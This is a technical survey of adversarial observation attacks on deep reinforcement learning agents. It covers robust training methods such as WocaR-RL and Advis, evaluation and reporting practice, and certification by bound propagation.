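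An agent's weakness can lie in its plan as well as in its neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed the best ordinary policy for a small grid without using a neural network. An adversary that could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell repeatedly made it walk into a trap. A policy with eight internal memory states earned close to the perfect reward against the same adversary. But the adversary was not adapted to this second policy, so the result is not a worst case for it.

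### Attacks that work one step at a time

Most attacks on neural policies use gradients. An attacker who knows the network's weights can calculate how a small change to each input number would affect the output. The simplest attack changes every number by the full budget ε in the more harmful direction. A stronger version takes several smaller steps and brings the observation back within the budget if it goes over. The attacker must still define what counts as harmful, and in older attacks does so separately at each time step.

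MinBest makes the agent's preferred action as unlikely as possible. MinQ steers the agent toward the action with the lowest value under a Q-function, which estimates the return from taking an action in a given state and following the policy afterward. MaxDiff, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020 as the "maximal action difference" attack, pushes the agent's action probabilities as far as possible from their normal values, whether or not the new action is bad.

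MaxDiff has some support in theory. Zhang and colleagues prove that the strongest adversary can lower the value of any state by at most

2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max × D,

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute size and D is the largest change in action probabilities that the adversary can cause in any state. (D is a total variation distance, which runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change.) If an adversary can barely change the agent's actions, it can barely hurt the agent. The converse doesn't hold, since a large change may be harmless. The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, it comes to about 19,800 × R_max × D, while no two returns can differ by more than 200 × R_max. It therefore says something useful only if D is below about 1%.

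Robust SARSA, from the same paper, improves on MinQ by learning a new Q-function for the attack, because the one from training may be inaccurate and some training methods never produce one. The attacker watches the fixed policy act, fits a Q-function to the rewards that follow, and adds a penalty that keeps the estimate from changing sharply when an action changes slightly. Without this penalty, the gradient may point toward an error in the Q-function rather than a harmful action. Zhang and colleagues also corrected an earlier version of the Q-function attack, which had wrongly evaluated actions as if the false observation were the true state.

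None of these four attacks finds the collision in the braking-car example. At Far, the normal Q-values are 10 for going and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for braking, so MinQ shows "Near" and the car brakes. Robust SARSA does the same because it estimates the same values. MinBest and MaxDiff also show "Near", because that is the only reading that changes the action. All four attacks leave the car parked with a return of 0.

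The fault lies in the Q-values, which are calculated as if the attack ends after one step and the car then drives normally. If the attack continues, going is worth −89 and braking is worth 0.9 × (−89) = −80.1. Choosing the action with the lowest of these values would lead to the collision, but calculating them already requires finding the strongest attacker.

Sun and colleagues prove that each of these kinds of attack has this weakness by constructing a small decision process in which the attacker can achieve its step-by-step goal perfectly and still miss the worst case. Better gradients or more computing time would not help, because they only bring the attacker closer to the same goal.

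### Attackers that learn to plan

The 2021 attack by Zhang and colleagues, usually known as SA-RL, treats the adversary's problem as a reinforcement learning task. A neural network receives the true state and outputs a disturbance. The attack adds this to the observation, clips the result to the budget, and passes it to the agent. The attacker's reward at each step is the negative of the agent's reward, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the network to maximize the total over the episode.

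SA-RL needs no access to the agent's weights or gradients, because it only runs the agent and records what happens. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe the learned adversary, since a neural network only approximates the best one. Planning made SA-RL's attack stronger on the four-legged robot Ant. Robust SARSA could make the robot stop moving, while SA-RL made it run backward and collect a large negative reward.

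SA-RL is hard to use on images. A 64 by 64 color image contains 12,288 numbers, and the attacker has to learn by trial and error how to change each one at every step. Most combinations of changes have no effect on the agent, so the attacker gets little guidance.

Sun and colleagues' attack, Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), exploits the fact that a false observation matters only through the action it causes. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, far fewer than the number of images an attacker could show the agent. One part of PA-AD, the director, uses reinforcement learning to learn what the agent should be made to do. The other part, the actor, requires no training and uses gradients through the agent's network to find an observation that produces that effect.

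If the agent always takes its top-rated action, the director simply names a target action â. The actor then looks for the observation that makes â beat its closest rival by the widest margin:

chosen observation = the ŝ in B(s) that maximizes π(â|ŝ) − max over a ≠ â of π(a|ŝ).

The agent acts on this observation, and the director receives the negative of the agent's reward. In the braking car example, the director only has to learn to request Go in both states, and the actor supplies the reading "Far" each time.

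If the agent chooses actions at random, the director instead picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, such as "less braking, more steering left". The actor shifts them as far in that direction as the budget allows.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director, working with a perfect actor, produces the strongest admissible adversary. The theorem holds for any finite decision process, fixed memoryless policy and per-step budget.

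Suppose the agent always takes its top-rated action. In each state, the strongest adversary causes the agent to take some action, and does so within the budget. A perfect actor can cause that same action on request, so a director that requests the same actions as the strongest adversary causes does the same damage.

For stochastic policies, the proof has to show that an attacker who considers only the largest possible shifts in action probabilities can still find the strongest attack. It uses an earlier result that, as the action probabilities in a single state move along a straight line and the rest of the policy stays fixed, the return rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant. So if a partial shift in some direction lowers the return, going further in that direction cannot raise it. The attacker can therefore ignore smaller shifts and search only over directions.

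The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the best director, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning may not find it in a large environment. The actor can also fall short, because in the standard version it takes a single gradient step, which can miss an observation that would have worked. For random policies, the actor also solves an easier problem, in which it balances the size of the shift against how closely the shift follows the requested direction.

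Two small control tasks suggest that these shortcuts need not matter much. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, PA-AD and SA-RL were equally strong. In MountainCar, where the lowest possible score is −200, PA-AD lowered the agent's score to −199.45, while SA-RL lowered it only to −128 with the same amount of training. MountainCar is the better test because its minimum is known, whereas two equally strong attackers could both fall short of the strongest possible attack.

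PA-AD needs full access to the agent's network. A developer evaluating its own agent usually has this access, but an outside evaluator who can only run the agent would have to use SA-RL or another method that needs no gradients.

### The original results

The table shows average rewards from Sun and colleagues' experiments. The Pong agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates a Q-value for each action and takes the action with the highest one. The robots use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. SA-PPO is a version of PPO by Zhang and colleagues that penalizes the agent during training if small disturbances change its actions.

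| Agent and task | Budget per step | No attack | MaxDiff | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 15 | n/a | 20 | −21 |
| PPO, Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| PPO, Walker | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| PPO, Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
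| SA-PPO, Ant | 0.15 | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

On the four ordinary robot agents, both planning attacks were stronger than both non-planning attacks. An evaluator who tested Hopper only with MaxDiff would have reported that it keeps 45% of its reward, but under PA-AD it keeps only 5%.

Planning helps only if the attacker can learn. In Pong, SA-RL lowered the agent's score by only 1 point, while MinBest, which doesn't plan, lowered it to −10. SA-RL had the better objective, but it could not learn to perturb thousands of pixels effectively in the training time it had. PA-AD trained for the same number of steps and lowered the score to −21.

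The results on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, show the limits of the theorem. SA-RL pushed the robot's reward down to −660, while PA-AD pushed it only to −356. Both figures are averages over 50 episodes, and the difference is too large to blame on chance in those episodes. Since an admissible adversary can force −660, the PA-AD attacker was not optimal, even though its formulation is. The table also does not establish that −660 is the worst case.

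The last row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on published robustness claims. Under MaxDiff, the SA-PPO agent on Ant scored slightly higher than with no attack. It kept 80% of its reward under Robust SARSA and 59% under SA-RL, which still looks good compared with the ordinary agent's −872. PA-AD, attacking the same agent with the same budget, reduced its reward to −1,296.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the budget in Pong is so small partly because of how the agent is trained. An image classifier learns to rate the correct label well above the others, whereas a DQN learns only to predict returns accurately. If two actions lead to similar returns, their Q-values will be close, and a tiny disturbance can reverse their order. In a test with similar network designs and a budget of 0.005, an attacker could force a chosen output from the Pong agent every time, but from an image classifier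 only 15% of the time. The networks were also small by the standards of computer vision, which may have made them more fragile.

These experiments date from 2020 and 2021, and the agents in them respond to a single observation or a short stack of recent video frames. Many newer agents have longer memories.

### Agents with learned world models

A world-model agent learns to predict how its environment will change and keeps an internal state that summarizes what it has seen so far. Each new image updates this state, and the agent chooses its action from the state instead of from the image alone. A single misleading image may have little effect because the state also depends on earlier images.

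*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks DreamerV3, a well-known agent of this type. It targets the critic, the part that estimates future return. Before the attack, the method uses gradients to find disturbances that lower the critic's estimate on 600 frames from ordinary episodes. It then extracts the 32 patterns that best account for all these disturbances.

During the attack, CIVA adjusts only the strengths of the 32 patterns instead of searching over all 12,288 pixel values. It takes eight gradient steps per frame and blends the result with the previous frame's strengths so that the disturbance changes smoothly. The table gives the average reward over five episodes on a simulated walking robot and on Pong, with each pixel changed by at most 24/255.

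| Attack | Walking robot | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | 21 |
| MaxDiff | 935 | 7 |
| PA-AD | 787 | 17 |
| One fixed pattern on every frame | 731 | 18 |
| CIVA | 704 | 3 |

PA-AD lowered DreamerV3's score by only 4 points, though it brought the older Pong agent to the minimum score with a budget about 470 times smaller. PA-AD's optimality theorem assumes a policy without memory, but DreamerV3 has memory, so this result doesn't show that world models make agents safe. The strongest attacker on such an agent may need to know both the agent's internal state and the environment's state, because the same false image can have different effects depending on what the agent remembers.

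Wang and colleagues' comparisons also point to incomplete searches. When they let the attack adjust every pixel freely, the walking robot kept a reward of 832, compared with 704 under CIVA. The unrestricted attack could have produced any disturbance CIVA can, so its search must have missed stronger ones. Liang and colleagues' searches also missed stronger attacks when they loosened the limit on how fast a disturbance could change. CIVA's choice of patterns mattered a great deal, since 32 random patterns left the reward at 887. Removing the smoothing lowered the reward slightly, from 704 to 697, but made the disturbance flicker more.

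CIVA is still a step-by-step attack, and it works by lowering the critic's predicted return, which doesn't necessarily make the agent act badly. As Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2020, the critic's estimate for a false observation measures how good the false situation would be, not how much harm the resulting action does in the true one. For example, a car that wrongly predicts a crash may simply brake. An attacker that learned from the agent's actual losses and could read its internal state might do considerably more damage. DreamerV3's score of 3 in Pong is therefore only an upper bound on its worst-case score, and the rules of the game allow it to fall another 24 points.

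## How many attackers to try, and how robustly trained agents fare

Robust SARSA, SA-RL and PA-AD each train a neural network before they attack. The strength of the attack depends on settings the evaluator picks in advance, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's weights. If the evaluator picks poorly, the attacker learns little and does little harm, so the agent looks robust.

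Attack settings that work well against one agent may work badly against another. Andam and colleagues trained six agents, each with a different robust training method, and attacked every one with 432 PA-AD attackers that differed only in their settings. For each agent they listed the strongest 5%, or about 22 attackers. The lists had little overlap, as measured by Jaccard similarity (the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one). An evaluator who tunes an attack against an old agent and reuses it on a new one may therefore rate the new agent as more robust only because the settings don't suit it.

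### The size of the search

Earlier studies typically tried 30 to 200 learned attackers per agent. Andam and colleagues tried 2,328 on each of three simulated robots. The table shows how they reached that number. A seed fixes the random numbers used in a run, so the same settings can give different results with different seeds. The computing times come from *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, in which the same three researchers used the same attackers.

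| Attack | Combinations of settings | Attackers, with three seeds each | CPU-hours per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust SARSA | 144 | 432 | 172 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |

The SA-RL and PA-AD attackers trained for 2 million steps, as long as the agents did. The researchers then ran each attacker for 1,000 episodes, for a total of about 2.3 million episodes per agent. The total is 1,382 CPU-hours per agent, or 8,292 for six agents on one robot. A 64-core machine could test one agent in a little under a day.

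Thirty attackers may not be enough to find an agent's serious weakness. Suppose 2% of the possible settings produce an attacker that finds it. If the evaluator picks settings at random, there is a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) that 30 attempts will all miss it. A 95% chance of finding it requires 149 attempts, or 299 if only 1% of settings work. Evaluators don't know this percentage in advance, and extra attempts won't help if the ranges they sample from exclude every setting that works.

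Andam and colleagues also compared their grid, which covers every combination of the chosen values, with random sampling from the same ranges. They trained 7, 14, 28 and 56 Robust SARSA attackers with random settings against agents trained by one of the six methods. No random attacker was stronger than the best one from the grid, but the gap narrowed as the number of random attackers rose. A small random search can therefore show with little compute that an agent is fragile, but an agent's good performance against it is weak evidence of robustness.

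### Training against the worst case

All six methods start from PPO and differ in how they bring the adversary into training. The simplest is smoothness regularization, or SA-Reg, the penalty in Zhang and colleagues' SA-PPO. Training minimizes the usual loss plus a multiple of the largest shift in action probabilities that an allowed disturbance could cause at the states the agent visits. The justification is Zhang and colleagues' bound on the harm an adversary can do. (*A Unified and Constrained View* corrects the constant in that bound, which rises from about 19,800 to 20,000 when γ = 0.99.)

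RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, also accounts for whether the shift would do harm. It uses bound propagation, which computes guaranteed ranges for a network's outputs from ranges for its inputs. From the output ranges, it takes the lowest probability a disturbance could give each good action and the highest it could give each bad one, then trains the agent as if those were its real probabilities.

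SA-Reg and RADIAL both treat each step separately. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates why this is a problem by describing an agent with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Smoothing makes the agent's movements steadier on either route but gives the agent no reason to choose the safer one.

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) accounts for the whole episode. It alternates between training an SA-RL attacker against the current agent and training the agent under that attack. PA-ATLA does the same with a PA-AD attacker. However, the agent learns to resist only the attackers it trains against, and these may be weak or all alike. Liang and colleagues found that a PA-ATLA agent on the Walker robot learned to hop on one leg, which they suggest may be a sign of overfitting to its attacker. PA-ATLA also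 took the longest to train in Andam and colleagues' tests, at 4.6 hours on HalfCheetah compared with 2.2 hours for SA-Reg.

Liang and colleagues' own method, WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust RL), needs no attacker during training. It trains a second critic to estimate the value of each action if the attack continues for the rest of the episode. When an action earns reward r and leads to state s′, the critic learns to predict

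r + γ × the minimum of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′ that an allowed disturbance could cause.

For the braking car, this gives −89 for going at Far and −80.1 for braking, the values that the MinQ attack lacked. WocaR-RL trains the agent to favor actions with high worst-case values. It also adds an SA-Reg penalty, weighted toward states where a wrong action would do more harm. An exact calculation of this kind would never overestimate the worst-case value, because bound propagation includes every action that a disturbance can cause, and possibly some that none can. But WocaR-RL estimates the value with a neural network that learns from samples, so the estimate is not a certificate.

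Andam and colleagues' method, Advis (adversarial importance sampling), reuses episodes that the agent played without an attacker. It weights each episode by how much more or less likely it would have been under attack. The weighted average of the returns estimates the return under attack, and training either raises this estimate or brings it closer to the nominal return. If the agent brakes with a probability of 0.8 and a disturbance could lower this to 0.4, each step on which it braked halves the episode's weight. Ten such steps would reduce the weight to about a thousandth, which makes the estimate unstable, so Advis works with short stretches of each episode and increases the budget slowly during training.

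Advis takes its attack probabilities from RADIAL's formula, which scores an action by how good it is with no attack. On the braking car, Advis would therefore estimate a return near 0 instead of −89, the same mistake MinQ makes. Training with an imperfect estimate can still produce a robust agent, so Advis has to be evaluated by attacking the agents it trains.

### Returns with and without an attack

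The table gives each agent's nominal return, followed by its lowest return under any of the 2,328 attackers. The per-step budgets were 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
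| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

Advis has the highest worst return on all three robots, but it still loses more than half of its nominal return on Walker2d. Robustness on one robot doesn't reliably predict robustness on another. SA-Reg keeps 77% of its return on HalfCheetah but 7% on Walker2d, and RADIAL keeps 99% on HalfCheetah but 25% on Hopper. The results also depend on the budget. When Andam and colleagues doubled the Walker2d budget to 0.1, the Advis agent's return under Robust SARSA fell from 3,190 to 910.

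No single attack produced the lowest return in all 18 cases. Robust SARSA did so in 10, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one, although some of the differences were tiny. Robust SARSA produced a lower return than PA-AD in 12 cases, even though it doesn't plan ahead and PA-AD had three times as many attackers. The difference was largest for the PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d, whose return was 4,701 under SA-RL and 3,737 under PA-AD but only 1,624 under Robust SARSA. That agent had trained against PA-AD attackers, which may explain why it resisted them better. An evaluator who relied on PA-AD because of its optimality theorem would have reported more than twice the return for this agent that Robust SARSA produced.

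Andam and colleagues developed Advis and wrote their own implementations of the other five methods they tested. They tried several training settings for each method, attacked the most promising agents with all 2,328 attackers, and reported the agent that did best. Because they used the same attackers to select the agents and to produce the published figures, all six methods probably look somewhat better than they would against new attackers.

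### Why WocaR-RL collapsed

WocaR-RL's return on HalfCheetah fell from 5,666 to −89, but Liang and colleagues reported a much smaller fall, from a nominal return of 6,032 to a lowest return of 4,269 under PA-AD. They used fewer attackers (100 each for SA-RL and PA-AD, and 30 for Robust SARSA), so a weaker search might seem to explain the difference.

Most of the difference seems to come from the training method. Andam and colleagues had removed the SA-Reg penalty from WocaR-RL to test each idea on its own. They put it back in *A Unified and Constrained View* and repeated the attacks. The worst return rose from −89 to 4,397 on HalfCheetah, from 596 to 1,151 on Hopper and from 185 to 4,444 on Walker2d. With the penalty, WocaR-RL did slightly better on HalfCheetah against 2,328 attackers than Liang and colleagues had reported against 230.

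The −89 is therefore a result for one component of WocaR-RL, not the full method. It suggests that a worst-case critic alone gives little protection if small disturbances can still change the agent's actions a great deal. On Hopper, however, Liang and colleagues found that WocaR-RL still did better than the ATLA methods when neither used the penalty. The published figures are not directly comparable, because the two teams used different simulator versions and different networks, with a memory in Liang and colleagues' agent but not in Andam and colleagues'.

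The penalty also raised RADIAL's worst return on Walker2d from 543 to 3,977, well above Advis's 2,155. So although Advis is the best of the six methods when each is used alone, combinations of older methods can beat it.

### Ranking agents by their worst attackers

With thousands of results per agent, the ranking of agents can depend on how the results are summarized. Suppose agent A earns 5,000 under 95 of 100 attackers and nothing under the other five, while agent B earns 3,000 under all of them. Agent A has the higher mean return, at 4,750 to 3,000. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, which here are the returns under different attackers. Over the worst 5%, agent A's CVaR is zero and agent B's is 3,000.

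| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Mean | 4,750 | 3,000 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 3,750 | 3,000 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0 | 3,000 |
| Minimum | 0 | 3,000 |

A has the better mean and median because most of the attackers are weak. A real adversary doesn't have to pick its settings at random from the evaluator's list, so the 95 failed attacks don't make A safe if any of the other five is possible.

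Andam and colleagues found a similar reversal on Walker2d. Advis had a higher average return than SA-Reg against the most effective 1% or 2% of attackers, but SA-Reg did better over larger fractions, up to the 10% they examined. SA-Reg's return of 401 therefore came from a small group of unusually effective attackers that a short search could easily have missed. On the other two robots, Advis did better at every fraction from 1% to 10%.

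They recommend small fractions for safety-critical uses and larger ones where rare failures matter less. But CVaR depends on how many weak attackers the evaluator included. If the evaluator adds 100 useless attackers to the example, agent A's average over the worst 10% rises from 2,500 to 3,750 and A overtakes B, although neither agent has changed. The minimum can't rise when the evaluator adds attackers, so it is the better choice for a worst-case claim. CVaR is still useful alongside the minimum because it shows whether the lowest result was isolated.

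A second average can hide failures within each attack. Andam and colleagues summarize the 1,000 episodes under each attacker by their interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters and averages the rest. An attack that made a car crash on one drive in five would leave this figure unchanged. The interquartile mean can also understate the expected return. If four episodes in five earned 400 and the fifth earned 6,000, the interquartile mean would be 400, while the expected return would be 1,520. This may have happened with SA-Reg on Walker2d, where the standard deviation was about 2,100. An evaluator who wants an upper bound on the worst-case return should report the ordinary mean, along with the share of episodes that ended in failure.

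### Does worst-case training make agents too cautious?

Training against the strongest attacker can teach an agent to stop pursuing its goal. Schott and colleagues show this in a small grid with one rewarding goal and several squares that end the episode with a penalty. A standard planning method that assumes the worst possible movement at every step avoids the path to the goal.

They solve this by weakening attacks during training so that part of the reward always stays within reach. If the best possible return from some state is 100 with no attack and 20 under the strongest one, then with α = 0.6, training uses only attacks under which a well-adapted agent could still earn 20 + 0.6 × (100 − 20) = 68. In the grid, α = 0.3 was enough for the planner to reach the goal. Roughly, the agent switches to a safer action if the worst-case gain is more than α/(1 − α) times the loss in normal conditions,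 which is 1.5 times for α = 0.6.

Schott and colleagues also tested this method on HalfCheetah. Agents trained against attacks of one fixed size resisted that size well but did worse against others. Agents trained against random sizes were robust over a wider range. The agent trained with α = 0.6 did better than both groups at every attack size tested and with no attack. This supports the idea that milder attacks can produce a stronger agent. But the main tests used a gradient attack that works one step at a time, so they don't show how the agent would perform against a large set of tuned attackers.

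*A Unified and Constrained View* offers a different answer, which is to fix the acceptable loss in advance. Training maximizes the nominal return J(π) subject to

J(π) − W(π) ≤ η × |J(π)|,

where W(π) is the worst-case return and η is the tolerated loss, such as 0.2 for 20%. A weight on the robustness penalty rises while the estimated loss is above the limit and falls once it is below. In ordinary regularization this weight stays fixed, and researchers have to find a good value by trial and error. The table gives the best result for each robot against the same 2,328 attackers. RaC (robustness as a constraint) is the name of the new method, which comes in versions based on SA-Reg and RADIAL.

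| Robot | Version | Tolerated loss | Nominal return | Worst return found | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 50% | 4,983 | 4,802 | 4% |
| Hopper | RaC-Radial | 20% | 2,617 | 1,487 | 43% |
| Walker2d | RaC-Radial | 10% | 5,585 | 4,644 | 17% |

On Hopper and Walker2d the attacks caused larger losses than the tolerance allowed. The training procedure can't compute W(π), so it uses an approximate bound and leaves out some terms that a guarantee would need. The tolerance is therefore a training setting, and an evaluator can't treat it as a certified limit.

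These results partly answer the objection. On Walker2d, the RaC agent's nominal return is 13% below that of WocaR-RL without the penalty, but its worst return is 25 times as high. On Hopper, the agents with the best worst returns had nominal returns about a quarter below the highest. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the application, so evaluations need to report nominal and worst returns together.

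### Software for testing agents

Andam and colleagues released their code as a library, advrl, which includes the three learned attacks and all six training methods. It runs tests on many processor cores at once and saves the seeds and the return of every episode. They wrote it partly because researchers had built each new method on older code and copied its errors. For example, later projects copied a bug in the original SA-Reg code that made the search for the worst disturbance take very small steps early in training, so it could hardly leave its starting point. An evaluator could use advrl as a starting point for the lane-keeping agent, whose observations are also short lists of numbers. Its attacks limit only the size of the disturbance at each step, so the evaluator would have to add the limits on faulty readings and on changes between steps.

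RoAd-RL, the library of Mohan and colleagues, includes a highway-driving task but no learned attackers. Its three attacks all use gradients one step at a time. The benchmark score is each agent's return averaged over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by its return with no attack. Undefended driving agents scored between 0.97 and 1.00, and Mohan and colleagues call the task largely robust. These attacks can't support so broad a conclusion, and an average over budgets can hide a failure at the largest one. One driving agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every defense. It may hardly use its observations, like the car that always brakes.

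The benchmark also tests defenses that filter observations before they reach the agent. One filter replaces suspicious readings with the last reading it classified as clean. It cut another driving agent's score to about 0.16, although the attacks alone had not lowered it. On a simulated moon landing, averaging the last three readings raised one agent's score under attack from 0.59 to 0.75. However, the attacks were not designed to counter the filter, and an attacker who knew about it might undo that gain. An evaluator should test the agent and filter as one system and include runs with no attack.

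*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general tool that lets testers change an environment before or after each step. Testers can use it to give an agent false observations, search for difficult starting conditions, and run metamorphic tests, which check whether results from related runs are consistent. In a pole-balancing task, it found more than 100 cases in which the agent succeeded from a hard starting position but failed from an easier one. Gimitest can't yet run tests in parallel, and its developers have not studied it with CARLA, a simulator for autonomous driving. On a single core, a search as large as Andam and colleagues' would take 58 days per agent.

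### What to report

A reader can judge a claim about robustness under attack only with enough detail to see how hard the evaluator tried.

| Item | Details to give |
|---|---|
| Search space | Every attack and the range of every setting; whether the strongest attacker used a value at the edge of its range, which suggests that the range was too narrow |
| Seeds | The number of training runs for the agent and for each attacker, with separate results for each run |
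| Episodes | The number per attacker, the mean and spread of the returns, and the share of episodes that ended in failure |
| Compute | Training steps and CPU-hours for each attack; whether the lowest return was still falling when the search stopped |
| Weakest result | The lowest mean return under any attacker, with the nominal return beside it and a saved copy of the attacker |

The evaluator should also rerun the strongest attacker on new episodes before reporting the weakest result, because the lowest of many noisy averages is partly due to chance. With 1,000 episodes and a standard deviation of 2,100, each average has a standard error of about 66 points. If 2,328 attackers were all equally strong, the lowest average would be more than 200 points too low. An error of that size can't explain a fall from 6,129 to 401, but it could easily change the order of two agents with similar results.

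## Bounding the actions an adversary can cause at each step

Guaranteeing a minimum return for an agent requires a proof that covers every admissible disturbance, including those that no attacker has tried. Many proofs start by determining which actions a disturbance could make the agent take at a single time step. If braking is the only such action for a self-driving car, no admissible disturbance can change what the car does at that step.

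These proofs rely on bound propagation, the technique that RADIAL uses during training. Evaluators can apply it to any trained network whose weights they have.

### Two ways to bound a small network

Suppose a small network receives two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, and has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

The function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network's score for braking is h₁ + 0.3 and its score for going is h₂, so the car brakes if the braking margin

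m = h₁ − h₂ + 0.3

is positive. With readings of (1, 0), the margin is 0.3 and the car brakes. The adversary may change each reading by up to ε = 0.1.

Interval bound propagation goes through the network layer by layer and keeps only a lower and an upper bound on each value. Its lower bound on a difference is the lower bound of the first term minus the upper bound of the second.

| Quantity | Undisturbed value | Interval | True range |
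|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| x₂ | 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| h₁ | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| m | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The interval for m includes negative numbers, so this method can't prove that the car will brake. Yet no admissible disturbance makes the car go. For m to reach −0.1, h₁ would have to be 0.8 while h₂ is 1.2, which would require x₁ to be 0.9 and 1.1 at the same time. The method lets h₁ and h₂ vary independently, although both depend on the same readings.

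Linear relaxation avoids this mistake by bounding each unit with a linear formula in the inputs instead of a pair of numbers. One such method is CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). In the example, the inputs to both ReLUs are always at least 0.8, so both units are active, meaning that they pass their inputs on unchanged. The margin is therefore

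m = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) + 0.3 = 0.3 − 2x₂.

The x₁ terms cancel, and since x₂ is at most 0.1, the margin is at least 0.1. This proves that the car brakes under every admissible disturbance.

Interval bounds remain popular because they take little computation. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) that these bounds can be quite weak for networks in general but become tight if training takes them into account. If interval bounds fail to certify a network trained without them, the evaluator should try a tighter method before concluding anything about the agent.

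### Units that may be on or off

Linear relaxation was exact in the example only because both units were active. With readings of (0.1, 0) and the same budget, the input to each ReLU can range from −0.1 to 0.3, so a disturbance can switch each unit on or off.

The method encloses an undecided unit between two straight lines. If its input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then

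u/(u − l) × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) × (z − l).

Here the slope is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so each unit's output is between 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.075. Using the lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂ gives

m ≥ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.75(x₁ + x₂) − 0.075 + 0.3 = 0.225 − 1.5x₂ ≥ 0.075.

The true minimum is 0.1, and interval bounds give 0. The relaxation's bound is slightly loose because its lower line is at −0.075 when z = −0.1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. This error grows with the budget and carries into later layers. CROWN reduces it by letting the two lines have different slopes.

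An exact answer requires splitting the problem into cases. Two undecided units have four on/off combinations, and in each one the network is linear and easy to minimize. In the example, the lowest of the four results is 0.1. But 50 undecided units have about 10¹⁵ combinations, so practical verifiers use branch and bound, splitting a few units at a time and dropping any case once its bound is good enough.

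### The share of actions that cannot change

The action certification rate (ACR), which Zhang and colleagues used in 2020, is the share of time steps at which bound propagation proves that no admissible disturbance can change the agent's action. The proof must show that the chosen action scores higher than every alternative under every such disturbance.

An ACR of exactly 100% can certify the whole episode. If the policy and the environment are deterministic and no disturbance can change the first action, the agent reaches the same second state as it would without an attack. The same reasoning applies to every later action, so the return from that starting point under any attack equals the nominal return.

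An ACR below 100% gives little information about the return. If a drive has 1,000 steps and the ACR is 99.9%, an adversary might still make the car swerve off the road at the one uncertified step. After that step, the car may also be in states that the evaluator never checked. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that changing a single early action can put the agent on an entirely different trajectory.

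A low ACR doesn't prove that an agent is fragile. Some of the actions an attack could change may barely affect the score, and the bounds may be too loose to certify others that it couldn't change. In Pong with a budget of 1/255, Zhang and colleagues' robust agent had an ACR of 100% and the RADIAL agent had 89%, but both scored a perfect 21 under attack. At 5/255, Zhang and colleagues' agent scored −19.75, but the RADIAL agent scored 21.

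### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

When the bounds show that an agent's action might change, the agent still needs a way to decide what to do. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) proposed CARRL, which uses the bounds to make this decision while the agent is running. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) developed the method further.

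CARRL adds a layer to a trained deep Q-network. The true state could be anywhere within ε of the observation, so CARRL computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over all those states and takes the action with the highest bound. Each input can have its own budget, which suits a car that measures position in meters and heading in degrees. Linear relaxation gives the lower bound directly as

(linear formula at the observation) − (sum over inputs of εᵢ × |coefficient of input i|).

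For the margin 0.3 − 2x₂ at readings of (1, 0), this is 0.3 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1, as before.

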